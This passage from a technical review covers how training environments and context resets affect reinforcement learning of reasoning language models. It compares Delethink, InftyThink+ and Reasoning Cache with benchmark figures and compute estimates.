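If the best settings depend on the body and the game, someone has to find them for each new task, and tuning them one at a time can fail. *Automatic Environment Shaping* simulated a search that improved the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and so on, repeating until no further change helped. In each of three tasks, the search could get stuck at several inferior designs that differed from one another in two to four kinds of choice. The paper also tested Eureka, which has a language model (here GPT-4) write candidate designs as code. On the four-legged robot, human designers scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it wrote only the reward, 0.967 when it wrote only the observations, and 0.196 when it wrote both.

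Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, searched over all the choices together. Their task was optimal power flow, which means setting the generators and other equipment in an electricity grid to minimize cost or losses while keeping voltages and line loads within limits. They kept the grid problem fixed and varied 15 features of the environment, covering the reward, training data, observations, actions and episode length. An inner loop trained a policy in each candidate environment with DDPG, an older relative of TD3, and an outer loop used the results to generate the next candidate. For each of five grid problems, they tried 100 designs with three training runs each.

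The search matched or beat a design that Wolgast and Nieße had earlier derived by hand. That comparison somewhat favors the search, which had 300 training runs per problem, while the manual design was tried with only five settings of one reward weight. On one problem, the search also found policies that satisfied the grid's limits 7% more often than a conventional solver did.

For any given measure of success, only two to five of the choices had a statistically significant effect across the five problems. Wolgast and Nieße tested each choice separately at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce a little under one significant effect per measure. They left episode length out of the search because episodes of more than one step did drastically worse in early trials. Instead, they fixed the length at one step, which turns the task into a contextual bandit. They caution that this result probably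 wouldn't hold for grids with batteries that must be scheduled over time.

Wolgast and Nieße then took the best designs for two of the problems, trained for 500,000 steps instead of 40,000, and tested on new data. With DDPG, the designs still beat the manual one. With a different algorithm, SAC, the results were mixed. On one problem, the policy met the grid's limits almost perfectly but had the worst costs of the four combinations tested. They compare this to overfitting, with the environment fitted to the algorithm used in selecting it.

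### What carries over to language models

The starting-state results suggest that a reasoning model trained only from bare prompts may struggle to continue from a short carryover because it never practiced doing so, much as the narrowly trained Walker2D never practiced with bent knees. But the walker began with random weights, whereas a language model has already been trained on varied text, including plenty that starts in the middle of an argument. Context resets raised the accuracy of Aghajohari and colleagues' two smaller models even without training on resets, so pretraining can evidently supply some of the robustness that the walker had to learn.

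The mechanism behind the life-loss results doesn't transfer directly to language models either. When an episode ends early, DQN's training target leaves out the predicted later reward. GRPO doesn't predict later reward, so an early ending affects training only through the score it produces. PPO is closer to the Atari case because its value model does predict later reward.

Some evidence comes from pretrained models that play Atari without any training on it. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested models that take in both images and text, first ending each run at "game over" and then after a fixed 30 seconds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the game DemonAttack, the change lowered the standard deviation between runs from 36.3 to 13.7, partly because scores were lower overall. When they added a warning about lost lives to the prompt for another game, Phoenix, Flash's average under the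 "game over" rule rose from 177.9 to 195.4. They take this as evidence that the rule rewarded cautious play, but the rise is smaller than the standard error of 19.5 they report for similar runs, so it may be noise. None of the models learned from these runs, so the experiment concerns only how the ending affects measurement.

The robot and game experiments also can't show how these effects change with scale. Walker2D's state is about twenty numbers, and its policy has two hidden layers of 256 units. Reda and colleagues warn that more complex environments or algorithms other than TD3 could give different results, and results did change when SAC replaced DDPG. Researchers would therefore need to retest a reset rule or token limit tuned under GRPO with PPO before crediting the gain to the environment alone.

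## Reasoning in fixed-size chunks with a bounded state

Delethink keeps the questions, the checker and the learning algorithm of the standard long-reasoning environment, but has the policy reason in fixed-size chunks. When a chunk is full, the software deletes everything except the question and a stretch of recent text, and the policy continues from what remains.

### How a chunked attempt proceeds

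Three numbers define the procedure that Aghajohari and colleagues use. C is the largest amount of reasoning the policy can have in view, m is the length of the carryover, and I is the maximum number of chunks. In their main experiment C is 8K tokens, m is 4K and I is 5, with K standing for 1,024. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The policy reads the question and writes up to C tokens. If it emits the end-of-sequence token, the episode terminates.
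2. Otherwise, the software clears the key-value cache and builds a new prompt from the question and the last m tokens.
3. The policy reads the new prompt and writes up to C − m further tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the policy emits the end-of-sequence token or has used I chunks.

The one exception to the deletion is the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, which stay attached to the question throughout because they may contain a plan.

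Suppose C is 80 and m is 40 for the remainder question, leaving the exception aside. A policy that finds the cycle 2, 4, 1 at token 20 and then spends 60 tokens on a false start loses the cycle at the reset, unless it restates the cycle at, say, token 70. The software copies the last m tokens whatever they contain, whereas *InftyThink+* (2026) and *Reasoning Cache* (2026) have the model write a summary for the next round.

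The first chunk adds C tokens to the total and each later chunk adds C − m, so the thinking budget is

C + (I − 1)(C − m)

The main settings give 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K. Raising I to 23 gives 8K + 22 × 4K = 96K without enlarging the context.

Formally, Delethink replaces the append rule with two cases:

- inside a chunk: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by aₜ
- at a chunk boundary: sₜ₊₁ = the question, then the last m tokens of sₜ, then aₜ

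Both cases are deterministic. But the text doesn't show how many chunks the policy has already used, which affects the future. Just after a reset, the policy's input is the question and 4K tokens of reasoning, whether it is starting its second chunk or its last. It can learn from training roughly how long to reason, but it can't count down to the limit unless it keeps a tally in its own text. In the standard environment, the length of the text shows how much of the limit has been used.

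### Learning across the resets

To apply a policy gradient, the trainer needs the log-probability of a whole attempt. The resets are deterministic and don't depend on the model's weights, so they contribute nothing. Only the tokens that the policy wrote matter:

log π(τ) = Σₗ Σₜ log π(yₗ,ₜ | xₗ and the earlier tokens of yₗ)

Here τ is the attempt, xₗ is the prompt that opens chunk l, and yₗ,ₜ is the t-th new token in that chunk. Each chunk becomes a separate training sequence, and each token's probability depends only on the text that was in the policy's context when it generated the token. A token carried into the next chunk counts as an action where it was generated and as part of the prompt in the next chunk, so the sum includes it only once.

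The rest is GRPO with small changes. The trainer adds up the contributions of all the chunks, divides by the total number of new tokens in the attempt, and averages over the group. The reward does not score the carryover directly, so the policy learns what to restate before a reset only because attempts that restate it succeed more often. GRPO's coarse credit assignment makes that signal weak.

### What chunking saves and what it costs

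At roughly n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, a full 8K chunk needs about 32 million, including the comparisons within the carryover.

| Total reasoning | Comparisons in one context (millions) | Chunks | Comparisons in chunks (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24K | 288 | 5 | 160 | 1.8 |
| 96K | 4,608 | 23 | 736 | 6.3 |
| 1,000K | 500,000 | 249 | 7,968 | 63 |

Re-reading the carryover after each reset offsets some of this saving, or all of it on short attempts. In the main setup, the policy re-reads (n − 8) thousand tokens in an attempt of n thousand tokens and avoids (n − 8)²/2 million comparisons. At 24K, it re-reads 16K tokens and avoids 128 million comparisons. Because the re-reading grows in proportion to n − 8 and the saving grows with its square, chunking increases computation on short attempts and reduces it on long ones.

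Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that chunking starts to reduce the total number of operations at about 30K tokens for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. At a million tokens, it cuts the total 17-fold. This is much smaller than the 63-fold drop in comparisons because the policy processes nearly every token twice.

The main experiment, at 24K tokens, was below the break-even point, so chunking needed slightly more operations than the standard environment. Training was still faster because the smaller cache let each chip work on more attempts at once. Each H100 generated 8,500 tokens per second with chunks and 6,000 without.

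| Part of a training step | Standard | Delethink |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the attempts | 170 s | 130 s |
| Backward pass, which computes the weight changes | 70 s | 80 s |
| Whole step | 248.5 s | 215 s |

The backward pass took longer with chunks, as expected from the number of operations. The paper's abstract reports 40% faster reasoning, which is true of generation speed, but the whole training step took only 13% less time.

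### The comparison at 24K

Aghajohari and colleagues started from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1. They trained it further on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition-style math problems with checkable answers. One run used Delethink and another used the standard environment, both with a budget of 24K tokens. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts per question. The researchers tuned the training settings in the standard environment, then used the same settings for Delethink, so any advantage from tuning should have gone to the standard environment.

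The Delethink run matched the standard run and scored slightly higher on three math competitions. *More Affordable Reasoning*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 2025 AIME scores of 31% for Delethink and 29% for the standard run. Delethink also matched or barely beat the standard run on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), which were not part of either run's training.

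A third run used the standard environment with a budget of 8K and scored 5.5 points below Delethink. This rules out the simple explanation that the other two runs tied at 24K because the problems never needed more than one chunk of reasoning.

The lead of two points is weak evidence that Delethink is more accurate. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each question, which kept the standard deviation from sampling below 0.4 points. But the AIME has only 30 questions, so two points is less than the value of one question, and that standard deviation doesn't include variation between training runs. They also used the 2024 AIME to choose which checkpoint of each run to report, so scores on that exam are slightly inflated for both methods. The evidence that Delethink is equally accurate with less memory is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

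The gap was wider when the models reasoned for longer than they had in training. With 128K tokens, the Delethink model scored about 35% on the 2025 AIME and the standard model about 30%. The standard model stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model solved some problems only after using as many as 140K tokens.

### The 96K run and the estimate of 27 against 7

Aghajohari and colleagues then trained the Delethink model for 150 more steps on OpenMath, a harder set of problems, with I increased to 23 for a budget of 96K tokens. The new model reached 49% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, and it matched or beat the earlier model even when the earlier model had 128K tokens to think. The new model's attempts averaged 36K tokens on the 2024 exam and 42K on the 2025 exam.

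No standard run at 96K exists for comparison because it would have been too expensive. The new run changed both the training problems and the budget, so the gain may come partly from harder problems. Still, the run shows that training remains stable through up to 22 resets, which nobody could have inferred from the 24K run.

The paper estimates that training would take 27 H100-months (months of work by one H100 chip) in the standard environment and 7 with Delethink. The researchers extrapolated both figures from the time taken by single training steps at several lengths. The estimate assumes that attempts *average* about 96K tokens, but *More Affordable Reasoning* presents it as the compute needed for a 96K budget, and the model with that budget used well under half of it on the AIME. At 40K tokens, an attempt is only a little past the break-even point in operations, so most of the benefit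 at that length would come from the smaller cache.

### Untrained models already continue from truncated text

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy sometimes produces. Before any training, R1-Distill was as accurate with resets as without them, so Delethink began from the same score as the standard run. If the model had been unable to continue its reasoning after each reset, nearly all its early attempts would have failed, leaving little to reinforce.

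The table compares ordinary reasoning with chunked reasoning in three sizes of R1-Distill, none of them trained with resets. It shows the percentage of correct answers, as reported in the conference version of the paper.

| Model | AIME 2024, standard | AIME 2024, chunked | GPQA-Diamond, standard | GPQA-Diamond, chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.2 | 37.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| 7B | 53.1 | 64.8 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
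| 14B | 68.9 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 57.5 |

The gains on the AIME are large, but standard attempts had a budget of 32K tokens, while the 1.5B model's nine-point gain came from letting chunked attempts run to 128K. The 14B model's result on GPQA-Diamond is also uncertain, because the October 2025 version of the paper lists the model's standard score as 55.6 instead of 59.1, which changes a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.9.

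Larger models also worked with resets, though they needed more context. Aghajohari and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. With a 16K context, Qwen3 matched its ordinary accuracy and GPT-OSS came close to its own. With 8K, both fell short.

Resets could make a model fail particular questions without changing its average score much, so the researchers also compared which questions each method solved, using the majority answer over many samples. GPT-OSS solved 161 GPQA questions with resets and 159 without. Qwen3 solved the same number with and without resets, but not all the same questions. Of the questions it solved with at least one method, it solved 77% with both, about 11% only with resets, and about 11% only without.

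Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model trained on unbroken text handles reasoning in chunks so well because people's written reasoning, which models learn from, tends to restate earlier results when it needs them. They also point out that 8K tokens is about twenty textbook pages. Few competition problems require a solver to remember exact wording from that far back.

### How small the context can be

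Smaller chunks save more comparisons. In shorter training runs, Aghajohari and colleagues kept the 24K budget, varied C, and always set m to half of C.

| Context C | Chunks | Comparisons (millions) | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 5 | 160 | Best, by a small margin |
| 4K | 11 | 88 | Close to 8K |
| 2K | 23 | 46 | Worse throughout, but better than the untrained model |

The 2K setting started from a much lower score. Before training, R1-Distill models with a 2K context almost never finished within the budget, and their attempts ran far longer than with 4K or 8K. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to the repeated resets, each of which returns the model to an early position in its context, where it has learned to keep writing rather than conclude. Training recovered part of the loss, so the policy can still learn with a 2K context despite the severe handicap.

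The carryover can shrink more safely than the context. The researchers tested this without any training by holding C at 8K and varying m from 1K to 7K, adjusting the number of chunks to keep the budget near 44K. Accuracy barely changed for any of the three R1-Distill models, but larger carryovers required much more computation. A 1K carryover needs 6 chunks and 192 million comparisons, while a 7K carryover needs 37 chunks and 1,184 million comparisons, more than the 968 million needed for a single 44K context with no resets. For these models, the 4K carryover used in training was probably larger than necessary.

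Qwen3 benefited from a larger carryover on the AIME and on programming problems. The researchers link this to the model's longer native context and longer attempts. R1-Distill 7B also benefited once the context size C fell to 4K. A carryover that is large enough for one model or context size can therefore be too small for another.

Crosswords require the carryover to hold more information, because a solver must remember every word already in the grid. Aghajohari and colleagues tested Qwen3 on puzzles from CrossWordBench. On 7 × 7 grids, it got 32.7% of the words right in the standard environment and 32.2% with a 16K chunked context. On 14 × 14 grids, chunking lowered the figure from 24.2% to 19.7%. The larger grid and its filled entries can be too long for the carryover, and the model hadn't been trained to copy them forward. Training might teach it to keep a compact copy of the grid near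 the end of each chunk, but the researchers didn't test this.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, later found the same weakness on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When they applied Delethink's resets to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its score fell from 37.5% to 35.7%. In the attempts they inspected, the model had established its coordinate system and the goal locations early on, and the last few thousand tokens often left them out. Once the software had deleted those facts, the model could hardly recover them.

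### Where the accuracy gains come from

If chunking mainly saves compute, its gains in accuracy need a separate explanation. One possible explanation is that chunked models think for longer. Aghajohari and colleagues have some evidence against this from budget forcing, a technique that makes a model continue by cutting off its final answer and adding the word "Wait". As forcing raised the 1.5B model's average length on the 2024 AIME from about 17K to 25K tokens, accuracy fell steadily. In one example, the model found the correct answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens and confirmed it twice. After another "Wait", it reconsidered a part of the problem it had already settled and ended with 15. Extra tokens alone are evidently not enough to improve accuracy, although a model that has already answered may use them less well than one still working.

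Cao and Xie compare the two methods more fairly by giving both the same 32K tokens. They sampled 32 attempts at each of 220 competition problems. Without training on resets, chunking raised R1-Distill 1.5B from 16.1% to 17.3% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 40.4% to 44.6%. On the AIME problems alone, the smaller model gained two points, far less than the nine it gained in the earlier experiment with unequal budgets. So chunking can help at equal length, but much of the larger gain reported for small models depends on the extra length that chunking makes usable.

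Training with resets also explains less of the advantage at long budgets than it first seems. The Delethink model led by about 5 points at 128K when each model reasoned as it had in training. But the conventionally trained model gained nearly 4 points just by switching to chunks at test time, so it can make up most of that lead without training with resets. The lead is therefore poor evidence that the policy learned to write better carryover, although training with resets did reach the same accuracy with less compute.

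Cao and Xie tested whether a long context is harmful in itself. They gave R1-Distill 1.5B, without further training, a list of 64 multiplications to solve in order, each a three-digit number times a two-digit number. The problems are independent, so the model needs its earlier work only to keep track of its place in the list. With its full history in context, the model got 46.9% right overall and under 5% on the last few. When the context was reset every 2,048 tokens, with Delethink's form of carryover limited to 256 tokens, it got 70.7% right.

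Copying only the last 256 tokens did slightly better, at 74.0%, so keeping the first 100 tokens instead of more recent ones gave no benefit on this task. The test is unusually favorable to deletion because almost nothing was worth keeping. But it does isolate the harm, since later problems were no harder than earlier ones.

Cao and Xie saw one form of the harm on the competition problems, where some standard attempts repeated the same text until the budget ran out. Cutting the context greatly reduced this looping, and with the 4B model it nearly disappeared. A reset can break a loop by removing most of the repetitions that the model would otherwise keep imitating, provided that the carryover isn't full of them too.

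These results fit the speculation that pretraining on short texts favors short contexts. *More Affordable Reasoning* notes that Llama 3's pretraining, for instance, began with 8,000-token examples, about the size of Delethink's context.

Other independent comparisons are less favorable. *Reasoning Cache* also tried chunked decoding on Qwen3-4B-Instruct without training and found that its performance leveled off as the budget grew, perhaps because prompts that start mid-argument are unlike those the model was trained on. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports a plateau at about 93% on the 2025 AIME for what it calls Markovian Thinking. But the version it describes adds earlier answers to the context and lets reasoning accumulate, which is nearly the opposite of keeping the state at a fixed size, so the result is weak evidence about Delethink.

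All of these comparisons apply resets to models that never trained with them. No published work appears to replicate the training result on a larger model, so the claim that reinforcement learning works as well with resets as without them still rests mainly on one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Whether cheaper attention removes the need

Delethink reduces the computation that long reasoning requires, but another option is to accept that computation. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a small reasoning model that was trained in a single 64K context from the start, after its developers found that an early stage with a tight length limit weakened its long reasoning. By the count used above, a full 64K attempt needs 2,048 million comparisons in one context and 480 million in Delethink's chunks. Delethink would cut the comparisons about fourfold, but the larger number was evidently manageable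 for a model this small.

The stronger alternative to chunking is a network that needs less compute and memory for long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that combines a short sliding window with a compressed record of the full text. The model reads only selected entries in that record and shares them between layers. Lengthening the context from 4K to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. Llama-3-70B needs 328 gigabytes for the same length.

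On a rough count, Delethink would use more computation with such a model than a single context would, at any length up to a million tokens. Keeping the context short could save at most a fifth of the computation for each new token, while re-reading would add roughly half to the computation for generation. With m set to half of C, the policy re-reads about one old token for every new one it writes, and V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

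The memory saving would remain, but it would matter less. DeepSeek still counts storing and moving caches among the main obstacles to cheaper deployment, because a service that handles many long agent sessions has to store all their caches. A fixed context would limit the size of each session's cache.

Not every team has access to a model with attention that takes less compute, either. DeepSeek built sparse attention into V4.1-Flash and pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens. For a team that wants to train an ordinary open model to reason for 100K tokens, chunking remains easier. The two approaches are also partly complementary. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that if models can reason well from a bounded stretch of recent text, architectures that restrict attention should lose little on reasoning tasks, even if they do badly at finding a detail in a long document.

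Resetting the context could still improve accuracy in a model that needs little compute for long contexts. Such a model can loop or lose its place, and V4.1-Flash might do either late in a long attempt. Cao and Xie measured those problems only in models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters with ordinary attention, so it is unclear whether resets would help a large model with sparse attention.

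## What text to carry across a context reset

Delethink carries over the most recent tokens, so a reset can delete a fact the policy still needs. Other methods have the model write a summary before each reset, or replace the history with an exact description of the current position. The methods differ mainly in whether the text they carry over keeps everything the rest of the solution depends on.

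### When a short text is enough

Yuan and Xie use the standard definition from reinforcement learning. Let f be a rule that shortens a history h to a text f(h). The short text is a sufficient state if any two histories with the same short text also have the same future:

if f(h) = f(h′), then every action leads to the same probabilities of next states and rewards after h as after h′

For a math problem, that definition leaves out the cost of lost work. Only the final answer earns a reward, and the question, which every method keeps, determines which answer is right. A solver with unlimited time could lose all its notes and still succeed, but a language model has a limited number of tokens and may have no room to repeat what it has lost. A practical measure, for a given policy and number of remaining tokens, is

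loss = P(correct | full text so far) − P(correct | question and carryover)

The carryover is sufficient for that policy if the loss is zero. The loss can be negative, because old text sometimes makes the policy perform worse.

Carrying over only the most recent tokens is enough when each step depends only on the one before. For example, a policy might solve the remainder question the slow way, doubling the number at each step and taking the remainder after dividing by 7. It could then continue from the line "2⁵⁷ leaves 1" without seeing any earlier steps.

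Carrying over only the tail of the reasoning can fail when the problem requires a search. One problem in *Reasoning Cache* asks for the smallest sum of distinct perfect squares that together use each nonzero digit exactly once. A policy might find 1 + 9 + 25 + 36 + 784 = 855 early and then try so many worse combinations that they fill the tail. To continue after the reset, it needs the best sum so far and a record of what it has ruled out. If it searches in a fixed order, it can give that record in one line by noting its current place. Otherwise, the record grows with the search until it no longer fits in a short text. *Reasoning Cache* predicts that summaries will help least on such problems, because so many of the tokens record what the model has already tried.

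### Training a model to write its own summaries

*InftyThink+*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trains a model to decide both when to summarize and what to keep. It extends an earlier method, InftyThink, which taught the same format by imitation alone. An attempt proceeds in rounds:

1. The policy reads the question and, after the first round, its latest summary.
2. It reasons for as long as it chooses, up to a limit on the length of a round.
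3. It writes either a new summary, which starts another round, or a conclusion, which ends the episode.

Everything else is discarded between rounds. Because models don't produce this format unprompted, training begins with a supervised stage. The researchers cut the reasoning in 114,000 worked solutions at sentence boundaries into pieces of up to 6K tokens. A separate model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote a summary of up to 1K tokens for each piece except the last, and the policy learned to imitate the result.

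Reinforcement learning then uses GRPO with at most five rounds per attempt. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage across all rounds, including the summaries, so a poor summary in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a good one.

Some runs also reward efficiency. For a correct answer after n rounds, the reward is

1 − ((n − 1) / cap)²

With a cap of five rounds, correct answers earn 1, 0.96, 0.84, 0.64 or 0.36, depending on how many rounds they took, and wrong answers earn 0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify the small penalty for a second round. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, and seven take one round while one takes two. The slower answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would get among seven right ones. The shape of the penalty matters only when a group contains at least three different rewards. In practice,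 with a linear or logarithmic penalty, which deducts more for each early round, the policy cut its rounds too fast and accuracy fell late in training.

The main experiments used R1-Distill 1.5B, the model Aghajohari and colleagues trained with Delethink. The ordinary version also went through a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so this stage doesn't explain the difference between the two versions.

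| Test | Ordinary, before RL | Ordinary, after RL | InftyThink+, before RL | InftyThink+, after RL | With efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 26.7 | 38.8 | 29.5 | 50.9 | 44.0 |
| AIME 2025, % correct | 24.5 | 31.0 | 27.9 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, % correct | 29.4 | 29.8 | 32.3 | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| AIME 2024, seconds per answer | 159 | 175 | 103 | 103 | 58 |

The gain on the 2024 AIME is large, and three repeated training runs ended at similar scores. But in testing, ordinary attempts stopped at 32K tokens, while InftyThink+ had up to ten rounds of 8K each. The researchers found that the original model finished only slightly more problems with 64K tokens than with 48K, which suggests that raising the token limit helps little within a single context. They didn't repeat that test on the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

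The advantage was also much smaller on a larger model. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 52.3% on the 2024 AIME with InftyThink+ and 50.3% with ordinary training.

### How much the summaries themselves improved

To find out what reinforcement learning had taught the model, the researchers intervened at test time, either forcing it to summarize at moments it hadn't chosen or replacing its summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

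| Change at test time | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 50.9 |
| Summary after every 5K tokens | 28.4 | 48.4 |
| Summary at a random point between 3K and 6K | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Summaries by the outside model | 32.4 | 48.4 |

The outside model wrote better summaries than the policy did before reinforcement learning, but afterwards using the outside model's summaries lowered accuracy. *InftyThink+* concludes that imitation had taught the policy only the format, and that reinforcement learning taught it to write summaries that suit how it continues from them.

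Writing better summaries accounts for a minority of the improvement. With the outside model writing the summaries in both cases, reinforcement learning still raised accuracy from 32.4% to 48.4%, which is 16 of the 21 points gained overall. Most of the gain must therefore come from better reasoning between summaries or better use of them. Choosing when to summarize may also account for only a minority of the gain, since the trained model kept most of its gain even when interrupted at random. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the model had never trained with timing it didn't choose. Training a second model on a fixed schedule would show whether choosing the moment helps.

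*InftyThink+* backs its conclusion with an argument from information theory. It defines the best summary as one that keeps little of the reasoning but is highly informative about whether the final answer will be correct. The paper is right that imitation can't aim for this, because the example summaries were written without regard to the outcome. But the definition is flawed, because a summary that leaves the policy stuck makes failure nearly certain and is therefore also highly informative. Reinforcement learning instead raises the chance of success, which is a more useful target.

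### The claimed win over Delethink

*InftyThink+* also reports higher accuracy than Delethink throughout training. The researchers didn't run Delethink themselves. They plotted their results beside its published curve, which stops at step 700 on the 2024 AIME.

Both projects used the same starting model and training problems, but InftyThink+ added a supervised stage. InftyThink+ also allowed attempts of up to about 50K tokens in training, twice Delethink's budget, and 80K in tests. The supervised stage did little to raise the starting score, which was 29.5% after it and about 28% without it in the Delethink experiments. It had a much greater effect on stability. When the InftyThink+ experiments skipped it, ordinary reinforcement learning on the original model collapsed partway through in both runs. Aghajohari and colleagues completed 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on that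 model without a supervised stage, so the two setups can't be as closely matched as the comparison assumes. Self-written summaries may well be better than a tail, but showing that would require running both methods in one setup.

### Training on short attempts for long reasoning

InftyThink+ trains on whole attempts, so training a model to reason for 500K tokens would require attempts of that length. *Reasoning Cache* avoids this by training each round separately. In each round, the model reads the question and the current summary, reasons for up to 16K tokens, and usually reaches an answer. Given a second prompt, it then combines that reasoning with the old summary to write a new summary of one or two paragraphs. The software discards the reasoning and starts the next round.

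For each training problem, the model runs three rounds, and the trainer picks two of the summaries. The model writes eight new solutions from each, and GRPO scores every solution only on its own answer, so no credit passes between rounds. No scored solution exceeds 16K tokens. In a later stage, the trainer stores summaries in a buffer and starts new attempts from them. Each pass through the data extends the chain by three rounds, so the model practices on summaries from late rounds without generating a long attempt all at once. On the 2025 AIME with 192K tokens, this stage added 9.4 points with the buffer and about 4 without it.

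The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way. The figures in the table are percentages of correct answers, and "rounds" means 12 to 16 rounds of reasoning and summarizing, or 192K to 256K tokens in total. HMMT is a student math competition, IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology.

| Training and decoding | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
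|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one pass | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Original model, rounds | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary RL, one pass | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary RL, rounds | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning Cache training, rounds | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one pass | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |

On HMMT, the trained model reached nearly 70% with 512K tokens, 32 times the length of any solution it had trained on. Much of the benefit needs no special training, since running the original model in rounds added 17 points on HMMT and training for that format added about 10 more. On FrontierScience, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well when run in rounds. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialized reasoning model of the same size, did better on the AIME, but that exam is older than the others and the most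 likely to have leaked into training data.

According to *Reasoning Cache*, the gains arise because a model often finds it easier to produce a right answer from a summary of an earlier attempt, which it can check, than from scratch. Another language model classified the strategies used in later rounds, and the most common was checking earlier results, followed by trying a different approach. This advantage depends on the model following instructions, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained less from the method because it sometimes ignored the summary.

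*Reasoning Cache* and *InftyThink+* differ on whether to train the summaries. *Reasoning Cache* tried rewarding each summary by how often the next round succeeded. Training on that reward alone didn't improve the model, and adding it to the usual training made the result worse. The paper attributes this to credit assignment, since a good summary gets no reward if the problem is too hard to finish in one more round. *InftyThink+* avoids that problem by scoring the whole attempt. The starting models may matter as much. *Reasoning Cache* started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same outside model whose summaries beat those of R1-Distill 1.5B. It could already summarize well, so it had less to learn.

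### Separating the summary from the extra rounds

*Reasoning Cache* gives two reasons why carrying a tail stops helping as the budget grows. The tail keeps the model on the same line of thought when it is stuck, whereas a summary often prompts it to check its work or start over. Delethink also stops once the model gives an answer, so a larger budget goes unused.

The second reason is about when the episode ends, so the comparison changes two settings at once. It also can't show whether a policy trained with tails would level off too, because the model had not trained with Delethink's resets.

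A self-refinement baseline better isolates the effect of the summary, because the model also runs for many rounds but receives its entire previous attempt in each one. On HMMT, self-refinement scored 50.0% without training and 61.3% with it, compared with 56.7% and 66.3% for summaries. Replacing the full attempt with a summary thus raised accuracy by about five to seven points on HMMT, but by less than two on FrontierScience. Accuracy was lower when the summary contained only an answer, rose with more detail, and peaked at two or more paragraphs.

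### How irrelevant text changes reasoning

A full attempt contains everything its summary does, so its lower score needs an explanation. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested whether extra text does harm even when it is unrelated to the problem. They gave five reasoning models the same questions alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, or together with a second problem.

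The models nearly always reasoned less when other text was present, by up to 74%. With the Shakespeare passage, GPT-OSS 120B used 11,876 reasoning tokens on olympiad problems instead of 24,180, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In the traces the researchers inspected, the model briefly noted that the passage was irrelevant and moved on, so it wasn't confused about the task. In a closer study of 30 problems, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard ones.

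Most of the missing reasoning was the checking that the model would normally do after finding a candidate answer. To confirm this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. It stopped reasoning in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the question, and in 46% when 16K tokens of irrelevant text came before the question. With the irrelevant text, it also reported more confidence in the same reasoning.

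Another of their experiments closely resembles a context reset. They took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after the Shakespeare passage and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the passage stayed, and to 71.8% when they deleted the passage but kept the reasoning. That is close to the 72.7% the model scored when it never saw the passage. For Qwen3.5-27B, deleting the passage changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

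This is evidence that a reset can improve performance by removing irrelevant text, which these models don't fully ignore. Training helped only partly. When Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples padded with irrelevant text, its reasoning returned almost to full length, but its accuracy was still 93.8% with 32K tokens of Shakespeare in the context, compared with 96.1% without them.

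A model's own earlier reasoning is at least partly useful, unlike the Shakespeare text, so these figures don't show how much harm a real history does. They do suggest that carried-over text should be relevant as well as short, since a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. A relevant summary seems not to shorten reasoning. In the *Reasoning Cache* experiments, later rounds were about as long as earlier ones.

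### An exact state from a simulator

A summary is the model's best guess at what matters. For some puzzles, software can supply the exact state instead. Yuan and Xie used Sudoku, Sokoban, and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between cells. In all three, the current board is a sufficient state, because what can happen next doesn't depend on how the player reached it.

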